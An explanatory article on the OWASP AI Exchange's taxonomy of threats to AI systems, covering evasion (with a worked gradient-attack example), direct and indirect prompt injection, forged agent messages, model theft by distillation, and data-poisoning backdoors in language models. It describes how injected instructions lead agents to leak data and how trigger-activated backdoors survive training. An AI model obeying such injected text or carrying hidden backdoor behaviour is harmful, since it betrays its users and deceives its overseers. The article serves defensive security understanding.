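# Rob van der Veer's threat taxonomy for AI systems in the OWASP AI Exchange

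## The AI Exchange and the rule by which it sorts threats

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to the security of AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, hosts it, and contributors edit it continuously in a public code repository. Rob van der Veer, a Dutch specialist in AI and software security, founded the project in 2022 and still leads it. By November 2026 the guide had grown to 383 pages, according to the OWASP AI Exchange. It covers every kind of AI, from large language models to fraud detectors and hand-written rule systems.

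The guide centres on a taxonomy of threats, with a set of countermeasures, or controls, for each. The taxonomy sorts threats by where and when an attacker acts. An attacker can send input to a working model, interfere with the system during development, or break into the running system by ordinary means.

### Some basic terms

A model is the part of an AI system that turns input into output, for example a photograph into the word "cat". Developers of a machine learning model run a training algorithm over many examples instead of writing the model's rules by hand. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the output fits the examples. Van der Veer (2024), in *AI is just software*, the opening keynote of an OWASP conference in Lisbon, explained this with labelled pictures of cats and dogs. Training extracts regularities from the pictures, and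 the model then applies them to a new picture, "and hopefully it is right". A large language model learns from text by predicting the next word. Running a finished model on new input is called inference. In "membership inference", an attack discussed below, the word has its everyday meaning, because the attacker infers something about the training data.

Security specialists describe harm in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or a system without permission, which for AI includes altering how a model behaves. Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. Leaking a training set harms confidentiality, fooling a spam filter harms integrity, and flooding a chatbot with requests until it stops responding harms availability.

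### History and authorship

According to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, the project began in October 2022 as the AI Security and Privacy Guide, took its present name a year later to stress worldwide collaboration, and became an OWASP flagship project in March 2025. OWASP also gave flagship status to its GenAI Security Project, which publishes a top ten list of risks for large language models.

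Van der Veer said in the keynote that he widened the project because he concluded in 2023 that a working group he belonged to needed more expertise. The group, part of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, was drafting security requirements for the EU's AI Act. He already had a small circle of experts around the guide, so he publicly called for more and set up the Exchange to open the discussion on AI security to everybody. His employer, the consultancy Software Improvement Group, donated threat models.

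He is now lead editor of the guide and also works on the international standards for AI security and AI privacy. He shares the leadership with Aruneesh Salhotra, who handles collaboration and fundraising, and Behnaz Karimi, who leads the work on red teaming (testing a system by attacking it). Other contributors wrote much of the text. The contributors' page lists 83 people from 25 countries, with a note on what most of them did. For example, Niklas Bunzel of the Fraunhofer institute contributed substantially on evasion, Onurcan Genç on systems that retrieve documents, and Yuvaraj Govindarjulu on testing. The overview page gives a figure of more than 170 authors, which probably includes everyone in the closed authors' group. The contributors' page does not credit the taxonomy to anyone in particular.

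### What the guide covers and what it leaves out

The OWASP AI Exchange covers threats to AI assets, the things of value that are specific to an AI system. These include training data, model parameters, input, output and augmentation data. Augmentation data is what a system adds to the model's input, such as retrieved documents, standing instructions (the "system prompt") or an agent's memory. The AI Exchange describes AI security as the sum of threats to AI-specific assets, which it covers, and threats to all other assets, which other resources already cover. For example, if a thief copies a shop's customer database, ordinary security guidance applies, even if the shop also runs a chatbot.

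The guide also excludes attacks carried out with AI, such as deepfakes and machine-written phishing emails, because the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter* defines the subject as "the security OF AI". The charter does allow for an indirect connection, since an attacker who manipulates an AI system may turn it into a danger to others. Van der Veer nonetheless told his Lisbon audience that security staff should know about AI-assisted attacks.

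The threat catalogue is also limited to problems caused by an attacker. It excludes cases where a model invents facts or disadvantages a group of people without anyone's interference, although some controls, such as human oversight, help with both kinds of problem.

The boundary is less clear in one case. A model's output can contain a malicious script, which then runs in the browser of whoever reads it. The browser is not an AI asset, but the guide includes the threat because the model's output carries the attack.

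### The sorting rule, step by step

The AI Exchange sorts threats first by when in the system's life cycle the attacker acts. An attack made while developers are gathering data, training a model or obtaining one from a supplier is a development-time threat. Threats to a system already in operation are sorted by how the attacker reaches it. Someone who gives the model input and reads its output poses an input threat. Someone who gets in by another route, for example by breaking into a server to read other people's prompts, poses a runtime conventional security threat. The place where the attacker makes contact is the attack surface. Development has two attack surfaces, the engineering environment, where the developers work, and the supply chain, which delivers data and models from outside.

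The next step is to establish what the attack damages. The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes six impacts and groups them under three goals that an attacker may have:

- Disclose: the attacker learns training or test data.
- Disclose: the attacker obtains the model, meaning its parameters or the process and data that led to them.
- Disclose: the attacker learns input or augmentation data.
- Deceive: the attacker manipulates the model's behaviour and so misleads the people who rely on it.
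- Disrupt: the attacker makes the model unavailable, or makes it misbehave in order to upset normal operations.
- Disrupt or disclose: the attacker damages assets that are not specific to AI.

The attacker's goals are not always easy to tell apart. Corrupted behaviour counts as deception or disruption depending on what the attacker wanted, which a defender may not know.

A threat's class and impact vary independently. An intruder can copy training data out of a database during development. An attacker can also feed one person's data into the deployed model and study the output for signs that this person was in the training set. Both attacks breach the confidentiality of training data, but the first is a development-time threat and the second is an input threat.

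The AI Security Matrix organizes the threats by impact and attack surface. The version below keeps the OWASP AI Exchange's order and threat names, and adds a short explanation of each threat.

| What suffers | Where and when the attacker acts | Threat | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour, integrity | Runtime, model use | Direct prompt injection | A user gives a generative model instructions that make it misbehave |
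| | | Indirect prompt injection | A third party hides instructions in material that the model will read |
| | | Evasion | Crafted data leads the model to a wrong decision |
| | Runtime, break-in | Runtime model poisoning | An intruder alters the deployed model |
| | Development, engineering environment | Direct development-environment model poisoning | An intruder alters the model before deployment |
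| | | Data poisoning | An attacker tampers with the training data |
| | Development, supply chain | Supply-chain model poisoning | A model from a supplier arrives already manipulated |
| Training data, confidentiality | Runtime, model use | Disclosure in output | The model's answers contain sensitive training data |
| | | Model inversion and membership inference | An attacker reconstructs training data, or detects who was in it, from the model's responses |
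| | Development, engineering environment | Development-time data leak | An intruder copies the training data |
| Model, confidentiality | Runtime, model use | Model exfiltration | An attacker collects inputs and outputs and trains a copy |
| | Runtime, break-in | Direct runtime model leak | An intruder copies the parameters from the live system |
| | Development, engineering environment | Direct development-time model leak | An intruder copies the parameters from the developers |
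| Model, availability | Runtime, model use | AI resource exhaustion | Excessive or costly requests stop the model or run up the bill |
| Input data, confidentiality | Runtime, all IT | Input data leak | An outsider reads prompts or other input in transit or storage |
| Any asset | Runtime, all IT | Output contains conventional injection | The model's output carries malicious code into another program |
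| | Runtime, all IT | Generic runtime security threats | Ordinary attacks on the running system, such as password guessing |
| | Development, all IT | Generic development-environment and supply-chain threats | Ordinary attacks on development tools and software components |

The Exchange's clickable table gives the last row a runtime label, evidently by mistake, since van der Veer's 2024 slide puts the corresponding row under development. A more substantial gap is that the matrix has no row for tampering with augmentation data or for stealing it from storage, although the guide's threat-modelling questions include both.

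### Why attack surface comes first

The matrix starts with the asset and the impact, but the chapters of the guide follow the three classes. According to an early version published by OWASP, the list is meant to connect threats to controls, and the controls differ for each attack surface, so the threats have to be listed separately. Model theft, for example, appeared in three places, as "three very different attacks, with similar impacts". An attacker can break into the network of a live system and read the parameters from a file. An attacker can also take them from the engineering environment, for instance from a data scientist's version management system, or use the model as a customer would and reverse-engineer it from its answers.

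The current list of controls supports this. To counter theft by querying, a defender can limit the rate of requests and monitor for suspicious series of inputs. Neither measure stops an intruder who has already found the parameter file, so the defender also needs to protect the stored model, for example by running it inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of the processor. Even then, an attacker could steal an unprotected copy of the parameters from a developer's machine. A single entry called "model theft" would have to list all of these controls, and readers would have to work out which applied to which route.

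In his 2024 keynote, which he introduced as a series of stories rather than a structured walk through theory, van der Veer argued for the thinking around the three classes but not for the classes themselves. He found his slogan, "AI is just software", reassuring because AI needs things that organisations already know (teams, a life cycle, testing, an information security management system), but also alarming because people have a poor record of producing good software. He concluded from both points that an organisation should add AI assets, threats and controls to its existing security programme rather than build a second one. A taxonomy that puts break-ins and leaks in a separate class suits this advice, because a security department can recognise that class as its normal work.

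Van der Veer also gave a reason to treat development as a separate attack surface. AI engineers, he pointed out, unlike most programmers, work with real and often sensitive data, and the open source components they run in the training environment have access to it. In his company's benchmark, test code made up 2 per cent of the code in the AI systems examined, against 43 per cent across the whole benchmark. These figures measure code quality, not the frequency of break-ins, so they support his point about engineering discipline better than his point about attackers.

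Van der Veer's third consideration was who should do the work: AI engineers should handle mathematical defences, such as training a model on manipulated examples, and security staff and suppliers should handle conventional protection. This division only partly follows the taxonomy. His slide gives AI engineers both input attacks and model poisoning, although poisoning mostly happens during development. An organisation that assigned one team to each class of threat would therefore split up work that needs the same expertise.

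Readers of the guide still select threats by impact, and then find the defences by attack surface. In the threat-modelling procedure, they go through the impacts one by one and answer questions about who trains the model, who runs it, whether it can trigger actions and whether its data is sensitive. If the training data is not sensitive, for example, it needs no defence against model inversion. Indirect prompt injection remains a theoretical threat if the organisation's only worry about it is leaking company data and the system has no way of sending data to an attacker.

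### Attacks that cross the classes

Some attacks fall into more than one class. Van der Veer's best-known example concerns a missile whose model distinguishes friendly from enemy aircraft. An attacker gets into the training database and adds pictures of friendly aircraft with a red dot on them, labelled as enemies. The model learns that a red dot means an enemy. Tests do not reveal this, because no aircraft in the test set has a dot. Once the missile is in use, the attacker can make the model classify a commercial airliner as an enemy by shining a red laser dot on it. The tampering is a development-time threat, but the harm occurs through an input to the deployed model.

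The OWASP AI Exchange describes such attacks as "multiple threats in one" because they consist of several steps. In its second example, an adversary steals a model from the development environment, experiments on the copy until a manipulated input works, and then presents that input to the real system.

Listing the two steps of an attack separately works well enough for choosing controls, because each step has its own defences and stopping either one breaks the chain. It describes the attack less well, since two rows of the matrix do not show that one step prepares for the other. The guide addresses this with a note that attackers who have a copy of the model can prepare input attacks efficiently and unnoticed. The early version went further and listed "evasion after data poisoning" as a form of evasion.

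Threats to retrieval systems, which search a store of documents and add what they find to the prompt, are harder to classify. If an attacker adds a document containing instructions to the store, the guide calls this indirect prompt injection, an input threat. If the document contains false facts, the guide calls this data poisoning of the retrieval corpus, and it lists the protection of such data among the runtime controls. The name of the threat depends on the document's content, even though the attacker may have uploaded it through the same form in both cases. Dividing the attack into steps does not help much, because there is only one step.

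### Two classes with new names

The AI Exchange used to call input threats "threats through use" and runtime conventional security threats "runtime application security threats". The word "use" suggested that the attacker was a user, but in indirect prompt injection the attacker may never interact with the system, and only the planted text reaches the model. "Input" covers that case and is harder to confuse with the misuse of AI against others.

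The label "application security" was broad enough that the early OWASP version filed prompt injection under it, next to ordinary software weaknesses, while listing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a language model's safety rules) as an example of evasion. Prompt injection is now an input threat, and the label "conventional" signals that the remaining class contains familiar break-ins and leaks in which only the asset is new. The names for model theft also became more specific. Van der Veer's 2024 slide still called two of the three entries theft. The entry that works by querying the model is now "model exfiltration" and the other two are "direct" leaks, so the names indicate how the model is taken.

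### Links to ISO and European standards

According to its charter, the project's position is to drive standards rather than set one. The Exchange says it has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on threats to AI systems, and another 70 to prEN 18282, the European draft on cybersecurity under the AI Act. In 2024, Van der Veer put the ISO/IEC contribution at 78 pages. These figures count the pages submitted, not how much of the material remained after drafting.

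ISO/IEC (2026) published standard 27090 on 14 October 2026 as guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. An outline by the consultancy IsecT Limited (2026), *ISO/IEC 27090*, shows that the standard clearly resembles the Exchange. The standard covers attacks on AI systems but not criminals' use of AI, and an annex maps the attacks to the life cycle and to assets. The resemblance fits the Exchange's claim to have shaped the text but does not prove it. Work on both began in 2022 and van der Veer has taken part in both, so ideas could have travelled in either direction.

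The European document is still a draft, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) carries a warning that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. National standards bodies began their review, called the enquiry, on 7 May 2026, and the Serbian record, ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), gives 6 July as the closing date. In September, Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed the draft as under development. The catalogue entry for *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The remaining steps could be quick because, under an exceptional procedure for AI Act standards described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the organisations can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version.

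The CEN-CENELEC draft shares the Exchange's scope rule, covering only AI-specific matters and leaving conventional cybersecurity to other standards, but it does not adopt the three classes. Its chapter on measures is organized by type of attack (data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks, model flaws), with a separate clause on generative AI. The whole document has about 55 pages, fewer than the Exchange says it contributed. Model theft illustrates the difference in classification. The draft counts model extraction as a confidentiality attack and notes that such attacks exploit observable outputs, responses or interfaces. On that reading, the draft covers theft by querying, while theft by an intruder who copies the parameter file seems to fall under conventional cybersecurity.

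## Attacks made through the model's input

*Input threats*, the Exchange's chapter on these attacks, starts with controls that work against many of them, because attackers often have to try an input, look at the output, change the input and try again. Operators can make this harder by restricting who may use the model, limiting how often each person may use it, monitoring use, checking for unusual inputs or suspicious series of inputs, and rounding or hiding confidence scores (the probabilities that a model attaches to its answers).

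The value of a rate limit depends on how many tries an attack takes. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about seven days, but OWASP's estimates for the various attacks range from thousands of queries to none:

| Attack | Queries to the target model |
|---|---|
| Evasion or model inversion, without knowledge of the model | Thousands |
| The same, with full knowledge | Roughly a tenth as many |
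| Evasion with a small, localised patch | Tens |
| Evasion prepared on a substitute model | None during preparation |
| Prompt injection | Dozens to hundreds, or one ready-made input |
| Membership inference | One or more, depending on how many people the attacker checks |
| Model exfiltration | Grows with the variety of possible inputs |

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker supplies data that leads a model to a wrong decision, such as an email worded to pass a spam filter or a traffic sign with a few stickers on it. The model stays the same and keeps working on ordinary input. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The attacker can spread tiny changes over the whole input or change one visible patch, which is more practical on objects that a camera will photograph.

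OWASP divides evasion mainly by what the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with full knowledge has the parameters and can calculate which changes will have the most effect. A famous example, the fast gradient sign method, calculates a change p to the input x:

p = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, l))

Here l is the correct label, θ is the model's parameters, and J is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ is the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the step. The attacker adds p to x, which moves every input number by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

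Suppose a fraud detector multiplies three numbers describing a payment by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results, and flags the payment as fraud if the total is positive. A fraudulent payment with the values (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the detector flags it. Because the correct label is "fraud", the loss rises as the score falls. The score falls when the first and third numbers go down and the second goes up, so the signs are (−1, +1, −1). With a step of 0.2, the attacker changes the payment to (0.1, 0.4, 0.2). It now scores 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the detector no longer flags it.

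Each input number changed by at most 0.2, but the score dropped by 0.7 because the three effects add up: 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.7. An image has many thousands of numbers, so changing each by an amount nobody can see may be enough. Because a neural network is not linear, its gradient is a reliable guide only close to the original input. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

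An attacker with no knowledge of the model has to work from its output. If the fraud detector reveals its score, the attacker can raise the first number from 0.3 to 0.31, see the score rise from 0.60 to 0.62, and conclude that the weight is 2. Repeating this for the other numbers gives the whole gradient. If the detector returns only "fraud" or "legitimate", the attacker has to search for the point where the answer changes, which takes more queries. Hiding confidence scores therefore slows the attacker down but does not remove the threat. Partial knowledge, such as the architecture or the training data, shortens the search.

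The attacker can also prepare the input on a substitute model, then use it on the real one. The substitute may be a similar product from another supplier, a model the attacker trained, or a stolen copy. Such inputs often work on the real model too, because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between their answers. For this variant, OWASP drops rate limits, checks on series of inputs and hidden confidence scores from its list of controls, because the attacker searches for a working input on the substitute. It adds protection against model theft. OWASP's list of evasion types also includes evasion after poisoning, as with the red dot in van der Veer's missile example.

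Developers can defend a model by adding manipulated examples with the correct labels to its training data (adversarial training), or by blurring, compressing or adding noise to each input so that a finely tuned manipulation stops working. They can also compare the model's answers to the original and the distorted input, since a large difference suggests an attack. OWASP warns that adversarial training is expensive and may not help against new methods, and that checks for unusual input often miss evasion because attackers design the input to look normal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at leading conferences.

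### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A user's direct prompt injection counts as a jailbreak when it targets the supplier's safety training. Some jailbreaks exploit a conflict between two things the training rewarded, such as being helpful and refusing dangerous requests. Others use a form of input that the model can process but the safety training did not cover. The attacker may obtain forbidden information, the hidden system prompt, or an embarrassing or legally binding statement from a company's chatbot. The damage is usually limited to the attacker's conversation, unless users share a context or the system can take actions.

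In indirect prompt injection, the instructions come from a third party. One of OWASP's examples is a job application that contains an instruction for the model to invite the candidate, written in white text on a white background. In another, a language model can access a user's GitHub account and read websites, and instructions on one of those sites lead it to make the user's private code public. The user is the victim in this case and may never see the instructions.

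Both forms work because the developer's instructions and everyone else's text reach the model in one stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. David C concluded that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and that language models may be unsuitable for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

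OWASP likewise advises organisations to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the harm, which it calls "blast radius control". Of the seven layers of protection it describes, only two are meant to stop the injection itself. One is training and instructing the model to resist manipulation, and the other is filtering its input and output. For indirect injection, OWASP pairs filtering with input segregation, which means marking outside text as untrusted and telling the model to ignore instructions in it.

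The other five layers limit what a manipulated model can do. A person approves critical actions, though people soon tire of approving harmless ones. Automatic checks stop suspicious behaviour, such as an email summariser trying to send a thousand messages. The last three layers restrict the system's rights, first to those of the user it serves, then to those its task requires, and finally to those it needs at that moment. An email summariser that can read one user's mail but cannot send anything is of little use to a data thief, whatever instructions the mail contains.

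### How well the defences hold

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested indirect prompt injection in a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Participants planted text in an email, file, web page or similar source that an AI agent would read. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final answer to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 (roughly 3 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

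Although the attack success rates were low, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. But they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Newer models resist the competition's attacks much better, with success rates below 1 per cent for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that a team of AI agents working together could still succeed. The most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 66 of 100 scenarios when the agents had up to 320 tries at each. The researchers switched off Gemini's defences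 outside the model and asked for harmless actions, so the result measures the model's own resistance rather than a complete product's.

Filters do not reliably stop these attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past 12 published defences, including filters and special training, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most had reported attack success rates near zero. Filters can also make an agent less useful. In one test in *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter stopped every attack from a fixed list but cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. Attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time. These results support the Exchange's emphasis on restricting what an agent may do.

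### The line between evasion and prompt injection

OWASP distinguishes evasion, which uses manipulated data, from prompt injection, which uses manipulative instructions. An older version of OWASP's chapter *Threats through use* treated this distinction as a matter of convention. It defined evasion broadly as fooling a model with deceptive input, and added that people typically call this "direct prompt injection" when the target is a generative model.

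The present rule works well for models that cannot follow instructions, such as the fraud detector above, which treats every input as data. It works less well for language models. OWASP's examples of evasion include an attacker who changes a few words to get an offensive message past a forum filter that uses a language model. If the attacker instead added a sentence telling the filter to approve the message, the attack would count as prompt injection, although the model, the goal and the result would be the same. Similarly, the hidden text in the job application is an instruction, but it also fits the definition of evasion because it causes a wrong decision in the task the employer gave the model.

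An attacker can use gradients to adjust the pixels of a harmless-looking product photo until a model that reads it responds with toxic language. The technique is evasion, and the photo contains no words, but the OWASP AI Exchange classes the attack as prompt injection because the pixels work like an instruction.

If David C is right that a language model does not distinguish data from instructions, the taxonomy's boundary does not correspond to one inside the model. Nasr and colleagues also see jailbreaks and prompt injection as instances of the same problem as evasion, but they point to a practical difference. Simple algorithms fool image classifiers better than people do, while in 2025 skilled people still attacked language models more successfully than automated methods did. The agent swarm of Kurakin and colleagues suggests that this difference is shrinking.

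The distinction still helps in choosing controls. Adversarial training and input distortion suit a classifier, and restricted rights suit an agent that can send emails or change files. Both sets of controls are relevant to an organisation that uses a language model as a classifier.

### Forged messages between agents

Some attacks on agents work without instructions or the small perturbations typical of evasion. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) treats injected instructions as only one category of indirect prompt injection, since a model may also mistake an attacker's text for another part of its context. The Exchange has a separate entry for a related problem, agent message structure manipulation, a recent addition with no row yet in the AI Security Matrix.

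Here the attacker forges, replays or alters the structured messages that pass between agents, their tools and the software that coordinates them. A malicious tool might return a correctly formatted reply with a different recipient or file path in one field. The coordinating software uses the value without questioning it and carries out the wrong action. A filter that looks for malicious instructions would miss this because the message contains none. OWASP recommends signing messages, checking them against a fixed format, and treating messages from other agents as untrusted. Some cases are close to conventional security attacks, such as when an impostor joins a poorly protected channel between two agents, which exploits weak authentication as much as the behaviour of a model.

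### Disclosure, model inversion and membership inference

A model can disclose sensitive data in its output, such as personal details from its training set or from documents added to the prompt. The access rights that protected the original records do not carry over to the model, so a model trained on personnel files may repeat them to anyone who can query it. The main controls are to keep sensitive data out of the system and to scan the output for names, phone numbers, passwords and similar items. OWASP warns that when a chatbot displays its answer piece by piece and the filter checks each piece separately, a password split across two pieces gets through.

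Disclosure fits awkwardly among the input threats because it can happen without an attacker, and the Exchange otherwise leaves such problems out. A user may ask an ordinary question and receive a stranger's phone number. OWASP acknowledges that the data may come out "through normal use" and says the cause is that the data was included unintentionally. Grouping disclosure with the input threats is useful mainly to defenders, since the same output filter catches accidental and provoked leaks.

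In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data through a search much like the one used for evasion. For example, a face recognition model might return a confidence score for each employee. The attacker starts with a random image and keeps the changes that raise one employee's score, until the image begins to resemble that person's photographs in the training set.

Membership inference reveals less but takes less effort. The attacker presents a known person's record to the model, and unusually high confidence suggests that the record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

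Both attacks work better when a model has overfitted, meaning it has stored details of individual examples instead of general patterns. OWASP therefore recommends small models and simple model types, along with the general controls on access, query rates and confidence scores. Using a small model is practical for fraud detection but hardly for a general-purpose language model. Rate limits do little against someone who only wants to check whether one person's data was in the training set, and some forms of membership inference need only the model's answer, not its confidence score.

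### Model exfiltration

An attacker can copy a model from its inputs and outputs. If the fraud detector above revealed its scores, three queries would be enough, because the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would return its three weights. A large model requires far more queries, and the result is an imitation rather than an exact copy. The attacker can use it to save development costs, to prepare evasion attacks against the original, or to have a similar model without the original's safeguards.

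Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes large-scale attacks on its Claude models. Distillation means training one model on the output of another. The company accused three Chinese AI laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

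Anthropic said it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and other technical traces, in some cases with confirmation from industry partners. It did not publish that evidence, and it had an interest in the conclusion because it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Just Security. It is also debatable whether such copying is theft, since distillation is a standard technique that laboratories use on their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, placed the accusation in a long debate over the line between fraud and normal industry practice.

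Limits on individual accounts are not enough, because 16 million exchanges spread evenly over 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 each, which would not stand out. Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, and has tightened its checks on new accounts for education, research and start-ups. The guide recommends similar monitoring but warns that heavy, varied use may also be innocent. It also suggests watermarking, which adds a hidden marker that can help an owner prove theft afterwards, though this works better for an exact copy than for an imitation.

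According to OWASP, attackers can carry out exfiltration without querying the model, by collecting inputs and outputs from harvested logs or intercepted traffic. Rate limits and checks on input series do not stop this, because the attacker sends no queries. Preventing it requires secure storage and encrypted connections, which belong to the runtime conventional class. The guide lists both querying and collection under input threats because the attacker then uses the data in the same way, but its specific controls for exfiltration cover only queries and the marking of the model.

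### Resource exhaustion

An attacker can exhaust a system's resources by sending very many requests or very large ones. A "sponge" attack instead uses input designed to make the model compute for longer than usual, so even a modest number of requests does damage. If the operator pays a supplier for each use, the attack may run up a large bill while the service keeps working, which is called denial of wallet.

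OWASP recommends rejecting oversized or malformed input and capping the resources a single input may use, in addition to rate limits and monitoring. Agents need further caps because one request can set off a long series of model and tool calls. The guide advises operators to set hard limits on each agent's computing time, memory, network traffic and tool use, and to enforce them outside the agent, where a manipulated agent cannot change them.

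## Attacks on development, the supply chain and the running system

One reason van der Veer gave for treating development as a separate attack surface is that AI engineers work with real and often sensitive data. They need real data because a fraud detector trained on made-up payments, for example, would learn made-up patterns. *Development-time threats*, the OWASP AI Exchange's chapter on this stage, points out that this reverses a common security arrangement. The international standard ISO 27002 recommends separating development from production, but in AI the sensitive data is typically on the development side.

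In a May 2024 version of the chapter, the OWASP AI Exchange also justified a separate class on the grounds that data scientists typically work outside the regular software development environment. They install software packages in notebooks (documents that combine code, data and results), which the usual supply chain checks typically do not scan. The current version no longer describes the environments as separate, but it keeps the warning about notebooks. A malicious package in a notebook can change the model while engineers are still building it.

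The guide therefore recommends dividing the development environment so that engineers who collect data, engineers who train the model and programmers who build the application can each access only what they need.

### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates the data a model learns from. The attacker may break into the training database, intercept data on its way there, or corrupt the data at the supplier. Some attacks need no break-in: if a shop retrains its recommendation model on customer reviews, an attacker can open fake accounts and praise a product until the model recommends it more often. The OWASP AI Exchange counts this as a development-time threat, although the attacker only uses the live website.

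Poisoning that makes a model fail on ordinary input is called sabotage, and testers have a good chance of noticing it. Targeted poisoning plants a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears, like the red dot in van der Veer's missile example. In a fraud detector, the trigger might be a payment of exactly €731.42. Ordinary tests seldom include the trigger, and nobody can find the backdoor by reading the model's parameters the way they would read code.

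Defenders can store a hash of each training example, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. This is especially useful for datasets that list web addresses rather than contain the files, because the file at an address may change after the list is published. A hash does not help if the example was already malicious when it arrived. To find such examples, the OWASP AI Exchange suggests looking for ones that differ statistically from the rest, but warns that these checks can discard rare, genuine examples and miss poison designed to look normal.

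Engineers can also blur untrusted data or add noise to it, so that the model does not learn the trigger. This fails if the attacker can still edit the data afterwards, which is one reason to train the model in a separate, better protected area. Engineers can also split the data at random, train several models and ignore any that disagrees with the others, though this works less well as the number of poisoned examples grows. The guide also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are few of them.

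### How many documents a backdoor takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clean data dilutes poison in language models. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack counted as successful if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it.

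Poisoning worked with 250 documents at every model size tested, but not with 100. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents total 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens in the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion for the largest.

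Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Diluting poisoned data with clean data therefore looks like a weak defence for language models. Training on clean data after the poisoning had more effect, slowly weakening a backdoor in a separate experiment.

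Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The company also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any material into the training data, rather than producing enough of it. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survives the later stages that make a model helpful and safe.

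In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues investigated that last question with models of up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer, and the backdoor survived. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, they gave the largest model 32 attempts at each test prompt. It produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.7 per cent of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5 per cent with another.

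But 0.1 per cent of their 100 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much poison as the 250 documents contained. When the researchers used only 2,500 documents with the weaker trigger, the success rate was 1.4 per cent in a single training run. So a harmful backdoor that survives clean training may take far more than 250 documents. However, the attack grew stronger with model size, and leading models are much larger than those tested.

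The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, for example by requiring a person to confirm risky ones. OWASP recommends the same kind of protection against prompt injection.

### Tampering with the model itself

An attacker in the development environment can change the model's parameters, training code or configuration without touching the data. The OWASP AI Exchange calls this direct development-time model poisoning. The attacker can also replace the whole model, or hide code in the model file that runs when somebody loads the model.

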